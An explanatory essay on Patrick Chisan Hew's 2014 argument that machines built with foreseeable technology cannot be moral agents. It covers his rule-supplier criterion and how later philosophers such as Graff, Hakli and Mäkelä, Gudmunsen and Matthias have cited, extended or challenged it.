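# How machine ethics has received Patrick Chisan Hew's argument that artificial moral agents are infeasible

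## What Hew argued in 2014

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, ask how machines should behave when their actions affect humans and whether a machine could ever be responsible for what it does. Much of the discussion of responsibility concerns artificial moral agents, which are machines that count as moral agents, though some authors use the term for any machine built to make moral decisions. If a military robot makes an attack that nobody authorised, a court or a commander will want to know whether the robot can bear any of the blame or whether all of it belongs to people.

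Patrick Chisan Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) argues that no machine built with foreseeable technology can deserve praise or blame, and that humans therefore keep all of the responsibility for what such machines do. Hew does not address whether anyone ought to build an artificial moral agent. The paper was published online in May 2014 in *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 16, pages 197–206). Hew's background is in defence research. The Australian Army Research Centre's biography, *Patrick Hew*, lists a PhD in mathematics and intelligent information processing systems, a career in Australia's Department of Defence since 2000, and work on missile defence, electronic warfare and submarine operations.

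### Agents, intelligent agents and moral agents

Hew defines an agent as something that can act in the world, and a moral agent as an agent that is worthy of praise for an action it performed and can therefore bear moral responsibility for it. "Praise" is shorthand for praise or blame throughout. Hew thinks these definitions fit what the philosopher Kenneth Himma had called the standard view of moral agency, but does not claim that this view is correct.

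Hew defines an intelligent agent as anything that can close a loop from sensors to effectors (the parts that act on the surroundings) without human intervention. He took this definition from a standard artificial intelligence textbook and admits that it is very broad. Thermostats, cruise controls and the valve that refills a toilet tank all qualify. Engineers call such devices autonomous because they run without a person in the loop, but philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use the word for agents that can impose the moral law on themselves. Hew thinks the shared word has caused a good deal of confusion, since a machine can be autonomous in the engineers' sense while being far from autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

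Hew acknowledges that the idea behind his argument goes back to Aristotle. Aristotle held that people praise and blame voluntary actions, and that an action is compulsory when its "moving principle" lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. One of his examples is a man carried off by the wind. Hew interprets "moving principle" as the rules that a system follows, and asks where a machine's rules come from.

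That question can yield only a necessary condition, something a moral agent must have. Hew does not try to find a sufficient condition, a feature or set of features that guarantees moral agency, and remarks that this is perhaps *the* question of moral philosophy. A necessary condition is enough to rule machines out, because a machine that lacks it is not a moral agent, whatever else it can do. Meeting the condition shows very little, since the machine may still fail on other grounds. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016), Hew reused the same definitions to ask when a badly designed command system deprives a human officer of moral agency. Hew calls the search for sufficient conditions apparently intractable in that paper, and ends by pointing out that ethics has ways to deny moral agency but none to affirm it.

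Hew also wanted a condition that either a human or a machine could in principle meet, whatever it is made of. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular, because a condition that only humans can meet excludes machines from the start. Himma had proposed consciousness as a requirement, but it is hard to tell whether a machine is conscious. Hew suggests first checking whether the machine's behaviour is entirely at the will of some human outside it.

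### The criterion

Under Hew's criterion, a system is not a moral agent if every chain of suppliers of its rules ends, after finitely many steps, in humans outside the system. A supplier is whatever gave the system its rules of behaviour or gave another supplier its rules.

In symbols, let S be the system in question and let S′ stand for whatever supplied S with its rules. There may be several suppliers, so S′ is really a set: S′₁, S′₂ and so on. Each member has suppliers of its own, which make up S″, and the construction continues from there. Picking one supplier at each step gives a chain:

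S, S′, S″, …, S⁽ⁿ⁾, S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, …

Here S⁽ⁿ⁾ is the supplier n steps back from S. Hew denies S moral agency if every such chain leads back, after finitely many steps, to a supplier S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ that is one or more humans external to all the systems from S to S⁽ⁿ⁾.

The word "every" matters because the denial does not apply to S if even one chain never reaches an outside human. The number n can differ from chain to chain. The requirement that the humans be external accounts for systems with a person inside them. Hew's example is a human who lies in wait for a mouse and closes the loop from sensing to acting. That person may well deserve praise or blame if they decided to do so themselves, but perhaps not if someone else coerced them.

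Hew uses a mousetrap as his test case. Its rules are to monitor the pressure on the trigger continuously and to spring the trap if the pressure passes a threshold. On Hew's account, the people who designed, built, placed and armed the trap supplied those rules. Each of them is a human outside the trap, so every chain ends at its first step, with n = 0. The mousetrap is not a moral agent, and those people bear all the responsibility for what it does. Hew expects no disagreement about this, because a mousetrap is the simplest type of intelligent agent, and if it could deserve blame, so could any intelligent agent.

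Few readers will want to blame a mousetrap, but this example directly supports Hew's criterion only for n = 0, where people supply the rules themselves. The criterion also covers cases where the rules come from people indirectly, through other machines, and readers could accept or reject that generalisation. Hew's main support for it is that a mousetrap remains the same mousetrap, and deserves no more praise, however many simple machines helped build it.

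### Why learning and self-modifying machines fail the test

In the second half of the argument, Hew surveys seven technologies that might seem to produce their own rules and finds that each contains a human-written part that does not change.

| Technology | What varies | What stays as a human wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating programs | The number of copies | The program that writes the copies |
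| Self-modifying code | Other sections of the code, during execution | The section that performs the modification |
| Machine learning | The programs that turn inputs into outputs | The program that modifies them in the light of experience |
| Self-regulating and meta-adaptive systems | The system's behaviour, and its way of adapting that behaviour | The program that governs the adaptation |
| Self-organising systems | The configuration, as when a computer installs the driver for a newly connected device | The algorithm in the operating system that specifies the driver |
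| Evolutionary computing | The population of candidate solutions | The mechanisms of growth and selection |
| Hypercomputation (computing functions beyond the reach of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer) | The range of functions that the machine can compute | The rules of computation |

Meta-adaptive systems are the most instructive of the seven. An ordinary adaptive system changes its behaviour under a fixed logic, while a meta-adaptive system can also assess and revise that logic. Hew argues that the revision follows a program too, and that in the published examples a human supplied that program and it does not change. The machine may seem to take charge of its own rules, but its behaviour still traces back to a programmer, with one more step in between.

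In Hew's shorthand, a machine is praiseworthy only if outside humans have not supplied all of "its rules for behaviour and the mechanisms for supplying those rules". A machine can fail this test while following rules that no human wrote or foresaw, so Hew is not claiming that humans write every rule a machine follows, which would be false of machine learning. For example (not Hew's), a spam filter might have one part, S, that blocks mail and another, S′, that adjusts the blocking rules as mail arrives. No person wrote the current blocking rules, but a person wrote S′, so this chain ends at S″, a human, with n = 1.

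Hew applies the same reasoning to a more ambitious design. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers explored how to program a computer to be, or at least simulate, a Kantian moral agent, which would generate its own maxims and test them for consistency. Powers had already recognized that if programmers gave the machine its moral laws, the result would be human ethics working through a tool. Hew objects that the machine would still need rules for accepting new maxims into its collection, and that those rules would come from a programmer. He also says that machines executing an ethical principle their designers gave them are not moral agents, however well they perform.

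Hew qualifies the entries in his survey with phrases such as "in examples to date" and "in current implementations", and he offers no proof that a program must always contain a fixed part. His thesis therefore rests on both the criterion, a philosophical proposal about what rules out moral agency, and the survey, a report on the state of engineering in 2014, and either could fail even if the other held.

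### The loop that would escape

Hew describes one promising way out. Suppose that somewhere along a chain the next supplier turns out to be a system that has already appeared in it. In symbols, S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = S⁽ᵐ⁾ for some m no greater than n. From there the chain repeats:

S, S′, …, S⁽ᵐ⁾, …, S⁽ⁿ⁾, S⁽ᵐ⁾, …, S⁽ⁿ⁾, S⁽ᵐ⁾, …

The smallest case with two systems has m = 0 and n = 1. S′ supplies the rules of S, and S supplies the rules of S′. Anyone who tries to trace the rules to their source goes from S to S′ and back to S for ever, and at no step meets a human outside the system. The criterion then no longer denies S moral agency. (Hew places an adult human in her right mind here too, as a system that is among the suppliers of its own rules.)

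In practice, the loop requires a system that can rewrite whatever supplies its rules. Hew credits the computer scientist Alan Turing, who in a 1947 lecture imagined a machine altering its instructions beyond recognition, and notes a likeness to the "strange loops" in Douglas Hofstadter's books. Hew mentions neural networks as a possible route, but excludes those whose weights humans fix by training. He calls it an error to expect that machines will start to supply their own rules simply by becoming more advanced, and finds that error in *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons.

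Hew says that the loop may be possible but places it beyond foreseeable technology, and adds that speculating about whether such a system is plausible does not demonstrate that one exists. The paper is less definite about how much rewriting would be enough. In the passage on the loop, Hew accepts that the size of the changes is open to debate. In the conclusion, Hew sets a stricter standard, telling ethicists to watch for systems whose modifications erase the rules and mechanisms that people originally supplied. A program that rewrote its own rule-supplier a little and left most of the original code in place could meet the first standard but not the second.

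### Who is responsible instead

Hew concludes that, with foreseeable technologies, an artificial agent carries zero responsibility for its behaviour and humans retain full responsibility. His criterion for moral agency also provides a procedure for identifying those humans. If S is not a moral agent under the criterion, responsibility for S lies with the people who appear as S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ at the ends of the chains. For the mousetrap, these are the designer, the builder and whoever set it.

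Hew does not try to settle how responsibility should be divided among those people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had asked in 2007 whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the robot should answer for an unauthorised attack by a military robot. Hew's argument rules out the robot. How responsibility is divided between the programmer and the officer then depends on how far the case involved a faulty machine used correctly or a working machine used incorrectly. In the 2016 paper, Hew still reported knowing of no established procedure for dividing responsibility.

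The officer's place on the list depends on a broad reading of "supplier", because an officer who sends out a robot may not have written any of its rules. Hew counts the people who place and arm a mousetrap among its suppliers, so the procedure can include the officer if choosing when and where to use a machine counts as supplying it with rules.

Hew's criterion and survey together imply that the machine has no responsibility, but his conclusion that humans have full responsibility needs a further premise, that whatever responsibility the machine lacks must rest on somebody. Hew presents assigning that responsibility to humans as something the denial of agency already implies. He comes closest to defending it in a reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, on the ground that individual people chose to build or use the machine.

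Hew also thought the result was useful in engineering. In a 1991 NASA report on automation, Charles Billings assumed that the human operator carries ultimate responsibility, and noted that civil aviation treats this as an axiom. Hew claimed to have replaced the axiom with an argument that current machines cannot be responsible.

### What Hew added to earlier work

Hew names two precedents. The closer one is *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, in which Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are or may soon be moral agents. They describe an artificial agent as a machine controlled by a table that determines what it does next, and they compare tables that the machine cannot modify, can modify, and can modify fully. If the machine cannot modify its table, they argue, it is not a moral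 agent and its designer is fully responsible. Even if the machine can fully modify its table and has the kind of capacities for learning and intention that Floridi and Sanders ask for, the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

Hew agrees, and adds that in any machine built from foreseeable technology, the part of the table that makes the modifications stays fixed. One can therefore treat the machine as two machines: S, whose table changes, and S′, which has a fixed table and makes the changes to S. The verdict on machines with unmodifiable tables then applies to this one too, and nobody yet knows how to build a machine whose table is fully modifiable. If such a machine existed, Grodzinsky and colleagues would still place strong responsibility on its designer, whereas Hew accepts that a system able to supply its own rules might take on some of the responsibility.

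The second precedent is *Computers in control* (1999), in which the philosopher Arthur Kuflik separates six senses of "responsible" and asks in which of them a computer could be responsible for a decision. Kuflik allows that people may reasonably defer to a machine with greater expertise, but he argues that they cannot reasonably give up what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. This means they must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the machine is working as they authorised it to, and to withdraw the authority if it is not. Hew agrees with Kuflik that humans who program a computer to reprogram itself remain responsible in some sense for what it becomes.

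Hew finds that Kuflik does not defend the claim that humans can never relinquish oversight. He replaces it with the claim that humans will be unable to relinquish oversight of computers built from foreseeable technologies. Kuflik's claim is about what a reasonable person may hand over, so it would apply to a machine of any design. Hew's version depends on how people build computers, and it would no longer hold if someone built the loop.

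## How later papers cite Hew

Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* has received a modest number of citations. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 36 works citing it in a record indexed in December 2025, or about three a year since 2014. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 16, probably because it covers little outside philosophy. Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research, counted 64 readers of the paper on the reference manager Mendeley and six X users who had shared it.

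These figures don't measure how many authors rely on the argument, because a paper that only names Hew in a list counts as one citation, the same as a paper that builds on Hew's criterion.

### Two mentions in one introduction

*Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff 2024) appeared in the same journal as Hew's paper and cites it twice, both times in a list in the introduction. Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, does not describe Hew's criterion, use it as a premise or dispute it.

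The first list gives features that AI systems lack and that philosophers have considered necessary for full moral agency: intentions, "self-determination of rules", purposes, sentience and moral personality. It cites a different author for each, with Hew cited for self-determination of rules. The phrase is close to Hew's own wording, since he writes that a human can supply her own rule-supplying mechanisms and a foreseeable machine cannot. But it leaves out how little is formally needed to meet his criterion. One chain that never reaches an outside human is enough, so a machine that copied some of its rules from the behaviour of wild birds might meet the criterion without determining any rules for itself.

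The second list names four authors who are "less optimistic about the prospects of machine ethics": Miles Brundage, Hew, Robert Sparrow and Carissa Véliz. Graff then complains that it is not always clear what such authors are rejecting. They may mean only that no machine can be a full moral agent, or also that no machine can reliably make morally right decisions. The second claim is much more damaging to machine ethics, because most proponents of machine ethics never set out to build full moral agents.

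### What Hew denied

Graff calls a machine of the more modest type a functionally moral system. Within some range of situations, it does the morally right thing reliably enough, though it is not a full moral agent. Doing the right thing means choosing an acceptable option when some options are acceptable and others are not. Because a good record might be luck, reliability also requires that the system would choose well in situations it has not met. Graff calls the system strong if the range is very wide and weak if it is narrow. The weakest systems differ only by degree from devices too specialised to deserve the name, such as thermostats.

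In his 2014 text, Hew does not deny that machines can perform well. His verdict on machines that apply their designers' ethical principle, such as those of Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, holds for each machine "regardless of how well it performs". He treats an earlier proposal in the same way. Colin Allen and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a robot might count as a moral agent if its behaviour were indistinguishable from a moral person's, and later gave the idea up as a test of genuine agency. Hew objects that anyone who proposes such a test must explain why the robot, and not its programmer, is responsible. He also describes Ronald Arkin's plan to build ethical constraints into battlefield robots, which leaves ultimate responsibility with a human commander, and raises no doubt about whether it would work.

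Hew therefore rejects full moral agents but takes no position on whether functionally moral systems are feasible, so his thesis is compatible with any answer to Graff's question. His place on the list of pessimists is misleading if machine ethics means trying to build machines that choose well.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "artificial moral agent". Graff uses it for any AI system that its designers explicitly equipped with moral reasoning, whereas Hew uses it for a machine that can deserve praise or blame. A reader who applies Graff's definition to Hew's title will think Hew is saying that nobody can build a machine that reasons about ethics, which he never claimed.

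### Graff's own case against strong systems

Graff concludes that weak functionally moral systems are the best that people can hope for "with foreseeable technologies". The phrase also appears in Hew's title, but Graff's argument has nothing to do with who supplied the rules.

Graff starts from moral sensitivity, the ability to recognise which features of a situation matter morally and how. Graff draws the idea from four philosophers influenced by Aristotle (John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum, David Wiggins and Stuart Hampshire) and attributes three properties to it. No finite set of general rules captures it. People learn it through practice, as they learn to improvise jazz or translate a text. It also works somewhat like perception, in that a person often sees what a situation demands without reasoning towards it. The first property matters most for machines. In Nussbaum's example, a good friend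 responds to a shared history that no other relationship repeats, while a general rule can mention only features that recur.

Graff applies this first to top-down designs, in which programmers write the moral rules. Such rules have the form

F₁, …, Fₙ → A

where each F is a type of morally relevant feature and A is an action. Graff imagines a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. A rule might tell the robot to alert the family whenever refusal raises the risk of a lethal disease. Whether it should do so depends on how clearly the patient is thinking, on whether his relatives are overbearing, and on much else. The programmer could add the condition that the family be "appropriately concerned", but people show concern through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other signs, so this condition would need rules of its own and the problem would return.

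Graff accepts that humans also miss morally relevant features and that a rule-following machine might avoid some of their biases, but answers that people can correct one another. When someone points out what a person overlooked, that person may become more perceptive in general. Adding a rule to a machine corrects how it handles one type of case without improving its wider sensitivity.

Bottom-up designs learn from examples, but some learn only rules of the same form and so have the same weakness. Artificial neural networks look more promising because they extract features from raw data on their own. Graff cites a 2006 experiment in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and the network extended them to new cases with some accuracy.

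Graff's objection to neural networks comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. Humans mostly continue them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life, and a network shares neither. The care robot might learn to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread by reacting to anything shaped like bread. It would then also stop him from buying gluten-free loaves when they reach the shops. Image classifiers have failed in a similar way, labelling a panda as a gibbon after changes to the picture that no human would notice.

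More training data has reduced such errors in image recognition and text generation, but Graff doubts that it will do so in ethics. A photograph or a written text is easy to turn into a training example, but a moral situation can involve several senses and years of shared memories. Society also keeps changing, so new situations are likely to fall outside what the training covered.

The conclusion about learning machines is weaker than the one about rule-followers. Graff concedes that a trained network could in principle act as well as a good human, or better, and denies only that anyone could reliably know this in advance. People look for signs of understanding in a person, such as the reasons she gives and how she gives them. Graff says nobody can appeal to a network in a certain tone of voice or ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. That description fits an image classifier better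 than a current language model, which people correct in ordinary sentences and which offers reasons for its answers. Graff could reply that these reasons are poor evidence of understanding when they come from something outside the human form of life. The argument would then depend almost entirely on the claim about forms of life.

### Where Graff still sees a use for machines

The argument leaves room for machines in domains where moral sensitivity matters little. Graff requires that designers in those domains be able to list nearly all the features that could matter and state, without exceptions, how those features matter. Decisions made on behalf of a public body are the most likely candidates, because officials are supposed to ignore personal ties.

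Even so, some public decisions call for individual judgment. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly over innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists attributed this partly to officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms. Graff's more hopeful example is disaster triage, the rationing of treatment when there are too many patients. Most countries already use formal procedures for it, such as decision trees. These are rules of thumb, and Graff allows exceptions in both directions. Self-driving cars might be worth having if they save enough lives, even if they make some morally wrong decisions.

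A triage machine also shows how much Graff and Hew differ. If it applied a good decision tree correctly, Graff could count it as a weak functionally moral system. Hew would deny that it is a moral agent, because people supplied the tree, and would hold those people responsible for its mistakes. Both verdicts can be true. Hew's criterion would not rule out a machine with the self-rewriting loop that he left open, but Graff would have no more reason than before to trust that machine's decisions, and perhaps less, since its rules might no longer resemble anything a human wrote.

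Hew and Graff also use different evidence. Hew traces a machine's rules back to the people who supplied them. Graff says that people judging someone's moral competence generally look at how she acts and explains herself now, rather than investigating her moral upbringing. Upbringing still matters to Graff because it is part of what allows people to interpret those actions and explanations.

Graff comes closest to Hew's concern when discussing how much of the moral work humans do for a machine. Graff says a system hardly counts as functionally moral if people have to tell it which features of each situation are morally relevant. But this is help the machine needs while operating, whereas Hew's criterion would exclude even a machine that needed no such help, as long as people had supplied its program.

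In the conclusion, Graff says that some authors who worry about the limits of these machines seem to have been too cautious, and names Sparrow and Véliz. Graff does not mention Hew there, which is fair, since Hew never advised against using such machines.

### Hew's own extension, and two surveys without him

The clearest extension of the argument is Hew's own 2016 article on combat commanders, which discusses the warship USS Vincennes and the airliner it shot down in 1988. The article shifts the concern from the machine's responsibility to the human's, because a badly designed machine that bears no responsibility itself may still reduce that of a human whom everyone would ordinarily hold responsible.

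Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, is one of two recent overviews of artificial moral agency that do not cite Hew. Semler sorts theories into three groups. "Separatist" theories use "artificial moral agency" for something other than moral agency proper, "revisionist" theories change the definition of moral agency to fit machines, and "accommodating" theories keep the traditional concept and address whether a machine could satisfy it. Hew's argument would belong with the accommodating theories on which machines cannot. Semler lists ten capacities that machines lack according to such theories. These include sentience, emotions, understanding and, from Zacharus Gudmunsen, authenticity, but not the capacity to supply one's own rules.

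Semler does raise the question that Hew tried to answer. The thesis opens with an extraterrestrial called TJ and asks whether our judgment of TJ's moral agency should change if we learned that TJ came from biological procreation, a laboratory or a magician. Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack moral understanding and the mental states needed to act intentionally, though a future system might have both.

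The thesis also blurs the distinction between full agents and functionally moral systems. Semler lists Graff's moral sensitivity among the capacities whose absence prevents machines from being moral agents, although Graff explicitly argued against the weaker claim that machines can be functionally moral. Semler separately objects to relying on functionally moral systems, arguing that delegating a moral decision to an AI system is wrong even if its outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. Neither Hew nor Graff makes this objection, which would count against the triage machine however well it worked.

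The second overview is a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*. It covers ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and three older ones that define the field's terms. A single reviewer found them by searching Google Scholar for three phrases and following citations from the results. Hew's 2014 paper is not among them, but a selection this small could easily miss it, so its absence is weak evidence that the field has forgotten him. The survey takes its criteria for artificial moral agents (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. Hew had found those criteria hard to apply reliably.

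The ten papers discuss responsibility more than any other topic, and one of them contains an argument much like Hew's. Reiter and colleagues report Amanda Sharkey's view that humans inevitably intervene at some point in creating or training a machine, so their responsibility can never pass to it. For Sharkey, some intervention is enough to keep responsibility with people, whereas Hew requires every chain of suppliers to end with people. People would have built the first version of a machine in the self-rewriting loop, so Sharkey's argument would still apply to it, but Hew's criterion would not.

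## Objections to the criterion and to full human responsibility

Hew claims that foreseeable machines carry no responsibility for what they do and that humans carry all of it. The usual objection to the claim about machines is that humans also get their rules from others, so a test that excludes machines for this reason might exclude humans too. The objection to the claim about humans is that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. Most of the philosophers who developed these objections were not writing about Hew, so it isn't obvious how far their arguments apply to his.

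### Humans also get their rules from others

What Behdadi and Munthe (2020) call the "independence argument" in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* holds that a machine cannot be a moral agent because moral agents designed it. They find it in a 2006 paper by the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who held that computer systems will always be direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they come to act. On this view, a machine could have every other feature of a moral agent and still not be one.

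Unlike Hew's criterion, Johnson's argument would exclude even a machine with the self-rewriting loop from moral agency, but both trace a machine's behaviour back to people outside it. Behdadi and Munthe object to that step, though they do not cite Hew.

Their objection is a reductio, an argument that a claim leads to an absurd result. They quote Thomas Powers, whose Kantian machine Hew had discussed. Powers wrote in 2013 that parents contribute the DNA that serves as a child's "software and hardware", and that the lessons of an upbringing can also be represented as instructions from outside. The argument then runs as follows:

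1. Suppose that a system is not a moral agent if its behaviour comes from what others put into it.
2. A child's genes and upbringing also come from others.
3. So no human is a moral agent.
4. But adult humans are the standard example of moral agents, so the supposition is false.

Behdadi and Munthe argue that loosening the supposition does not help much, because any condition loose enough to admit humans will probably admit some possible machines. They borrow a distinction from Benjamin Matheson, who calls an agent strongly programmed if it cannot overcome the effects of its programming and weakly programmed if it can. Humans are weakly programmed, and a machine that can revise its rules through experience and reasoning may be too. Hew had also read Matheson and agreed that weak programming resembles a system supplying its own program. He added only that foreseeable technology cannot produce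 it.

The reductio does threaten Hew's criterion. Suppose S is an adult woman. Her parents supplied her genes, and her parents and teachers supplied her early lessons. They are all humans outside her, so these chains end at the first step, as the mousetrap's do. Unless she has some other supplier, she is not a moral agent under the criterion.

### Hew's answer about adult humans

Hew's reviewers raised this problem before publication, and *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* includes his answer. He proposes that an adult human S in her "right mind" is one of the suppliers of her own rules (S ∈ S′). One of her chains therefore runs S, S, S, … and never reaches an outside human. Her parents and teachers are still among her suppliers, but the criterion does not apply to her, because it requires every chain to end outside her.

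This works formally, but Hew's only reason for it is that people typically regard such an adult as a moral agent and that his criterion should agree with them. That is a reason to hope that S ∈ S′ is true, but it doesn't explain what the adult does that makes it true.

A human's ability to reflect on her rules and change some of them does not by itself explain why she passes Hew's criterion, because a learning program also changes some of its rules and Hew does not let it pass. He divides the program into a part that changes and a part that makes the changes, and traces the second part to a programmer. He never divides the human in this way. If he did, her present values would be one part and her capacity to revise them another, and she owes much of that capacity to her genes and upbringing. If he left the program whole, it would supply some of its own rules and would pass. Hew gives no reason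 for dividing the program but not the human, so at this point the exemption for humans does look like a stipulation.

Hew could try to justify treating humans and machines differently by pointing to how much humans can revise themselves, but few humans would meet the stricter standard he sets for machines in his conclusion. An adult who has abandoned her parents' religion and politics has not erased the mechanisms by which her brain learns or she feels pain.

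A more promising repair is to deny that parents supply their children's genes in the relevant sense, since they pass the genes on without having written them. If the supplier is natural selection, the chain of suppliers never reaches an outside human, and the woman passes the test without any need for S ∈ S′. A rabbit also passes, which is harmless because the criterion states only a necessary condition. But the repair changes the test, which would then depend on whether somebody designed the agent's rules rather than on whether the agent supplies any of them.

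The words "right mind" also need explaining. Hew allows that a human acting under coercion may not deserve praise or blame, and presumably he would say the same of someone whose values come from brainwashing. He does not say how brainwashing differs from education, which also changes people's values from outside. Philosophers who think responsibility depends partly on how a person acquired their values have tried to explain the difference.

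### Whether a robot's history counts against it

The best support for Hew's side comes from Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), which does not cite him. Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers will succeed with every such capacity, including critical reflection on one's own values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its capacities. They repeated and extended the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

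They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who in 1995 imagined two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Ann's values to Beth and remove the competing ones. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, and since their minds are now alike in every relevant respect, only their histories can explain the difference.

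On Mele's account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if she cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. He says the same of an agent whom a devil creates with such values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. This includes robots that learn, since a robot needs an objective before it has any motivation to learn. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the objective is a reward function, which programmers supply and the robot cannot discard. The reward function plays much the same role in this argument as the fixed, human-written part does in Hew's survey of technologies.

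To the objection that genes and upbringing program humans too, Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside influence does not in itself destroy autonomy and that the kind of influence matters. For contrast, they imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later gives up nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him but left him able to reject it. Distinguishing kinds of influence in this way would give Hew a principled way to separate education from brainwashing.

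However, Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so evolution could compel values too. Humans did not choose to mind pain or to want food, and most cannot stop. The mercenary, for example, still had these drives after he changed his politics. Such drives also guide a good deal of what humans learn. If an objective that it cannot shed deprives a robot of autonomy, it is hard to see why these drives do not do the same to a human.

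Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, takes up the related question of whether a responsible agent must have a certain kind of past or need only lack a bad one. He imagines agents who come into existence fully formed and have not yet acted. A newly finished robot with all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant would be such an agent. If responsibility requires a certain kind of past, the robot cannot be responsible for its first action, whoever or whatever made it. If responsibility requires only not having a bad past, the robot's responsibility depends on whether being engineered is bad in the way that being brainwashed is.

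### Gudmunsen's account of designed agents

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (University of Leeds, 2023), devotes a chapter to the claim that design always destroys the autonomy needed for responsibility. It attributes this claim to Hakli and Mäkelä and does not cite Hew. Gudmunsen thinks their reply about humans does not address the problem, because they say that the kind of influence matters without identifying how design differs from ordinary development. Some philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson, deny that there is a difference. For Frankfurt, what counts is what an agent is like now, even if a manipulator made the agent that way.

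Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of it, a term from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Roughly, the causal source of an action is the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it, so that the action would vary with that factor across many circumstances.

In another of Mele's stories, Diana, who can predict the whole future of her deterministic universe, assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. In an extended version she plans all of his actions. Diana is then their causal source, and Gudmunsen concludes that Ernie is not responsible. Conceiving a child does not make ordinary parents the causal source of its actions. The child would do nothing at all if they had not conceived it, but conceiving it has no strong connection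 to any particular thing the child later does. Gudmunsen calls parents a conduit for random, cellular and evolutionary processes. Other people may be the causal source of some of a person's habits or tastes, but rarely of enough of her actions to make her generally not responsible. Someone raised by a cult might be an exception.

This supplies a reason, which Hew's own answer lacks, for treating humans and machines differently. It also replaces his yes-or-no question about suppliers with a comparison of causal strength, which allows for autonomous machines. Gudmunsen concludes that design usually destroys autonomy but need not, because a designer could let natural forces become the main source of what a machine does. He recommends artificial evolution, which Hew had considered and rejected in his survey. The two agree about existing machines, since Gudmunsen thinks that every system designed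 so far lacks autonomy, probably including those that engineers call evolutionary.

On Gudmunsen's account, Beth would remain autonomous if she got Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, rather than through the dean and the brainwashers, because no agent would have caused the change. This is awkward, since her mind would be exactly the same in both cases. Gudmunsen accepts this consequence, but Mele does not, and Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in allowing for compulsion that no agent causes.

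Hew's criterion gives the same result as Gudmunsen's, since an electrical field is not a human at the end of a chain. This result fits poorly with the passage of Aristotle that Hew presents as a forerunner, in which a man may be compelled by other men or by the wind. Hew's formal version covers only compulsion by other men, which makes it harder to say that the criterion simply captures what Aristotle meant by compulsion. However, the criterion is only a necessary condition, so some other condition could still excuse a man compelled by the wind.

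### The responsibility gap

Even if Hew is right that the machine deserves no blame, it does not follow that people deserve all of it. Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes they do not. Matthias's article appeared in the journal that later published Hew's paper. The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in The Irish Times (2023), describes it as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but it has since given its name to a large debate.

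Matthias argues that it is unfair to hold manufacturers or operators responsible, as is traditional, for what a machine does if that machine learns, because they cannot in principle predict its behaviour. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

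Hew argues that machines bear none of the responsibility for the harm they do. To conclude that humans together bear all of it, he also needs the premise that every such harm carries full responsibility, which machines or humans must bear. Matthias denies this premise, and nobody thinks the same premise holds for harm done by lightning.

Hew agrees with Matthias that machines can be unpredictable, that layers of software and suppliers can separate a manufacturer from what its product does, and that some machines change their rules while in use. But he replies that individual people still chose to build or use the machine. Matthias had suggested in footnotes that society as a whole makes this choice. Hew disagrees, arguing that a person who follows others still makes a choice, unless someone coerces her, in which case the coercer is responsible.

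In this reply, Hew says only that he would assign "some of the responsibility" to those who build or use the machine, whereas elsewhere in the paper he says that humans hold all of it. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it is compatible with a responsibility gap, in which no one holds the rest.

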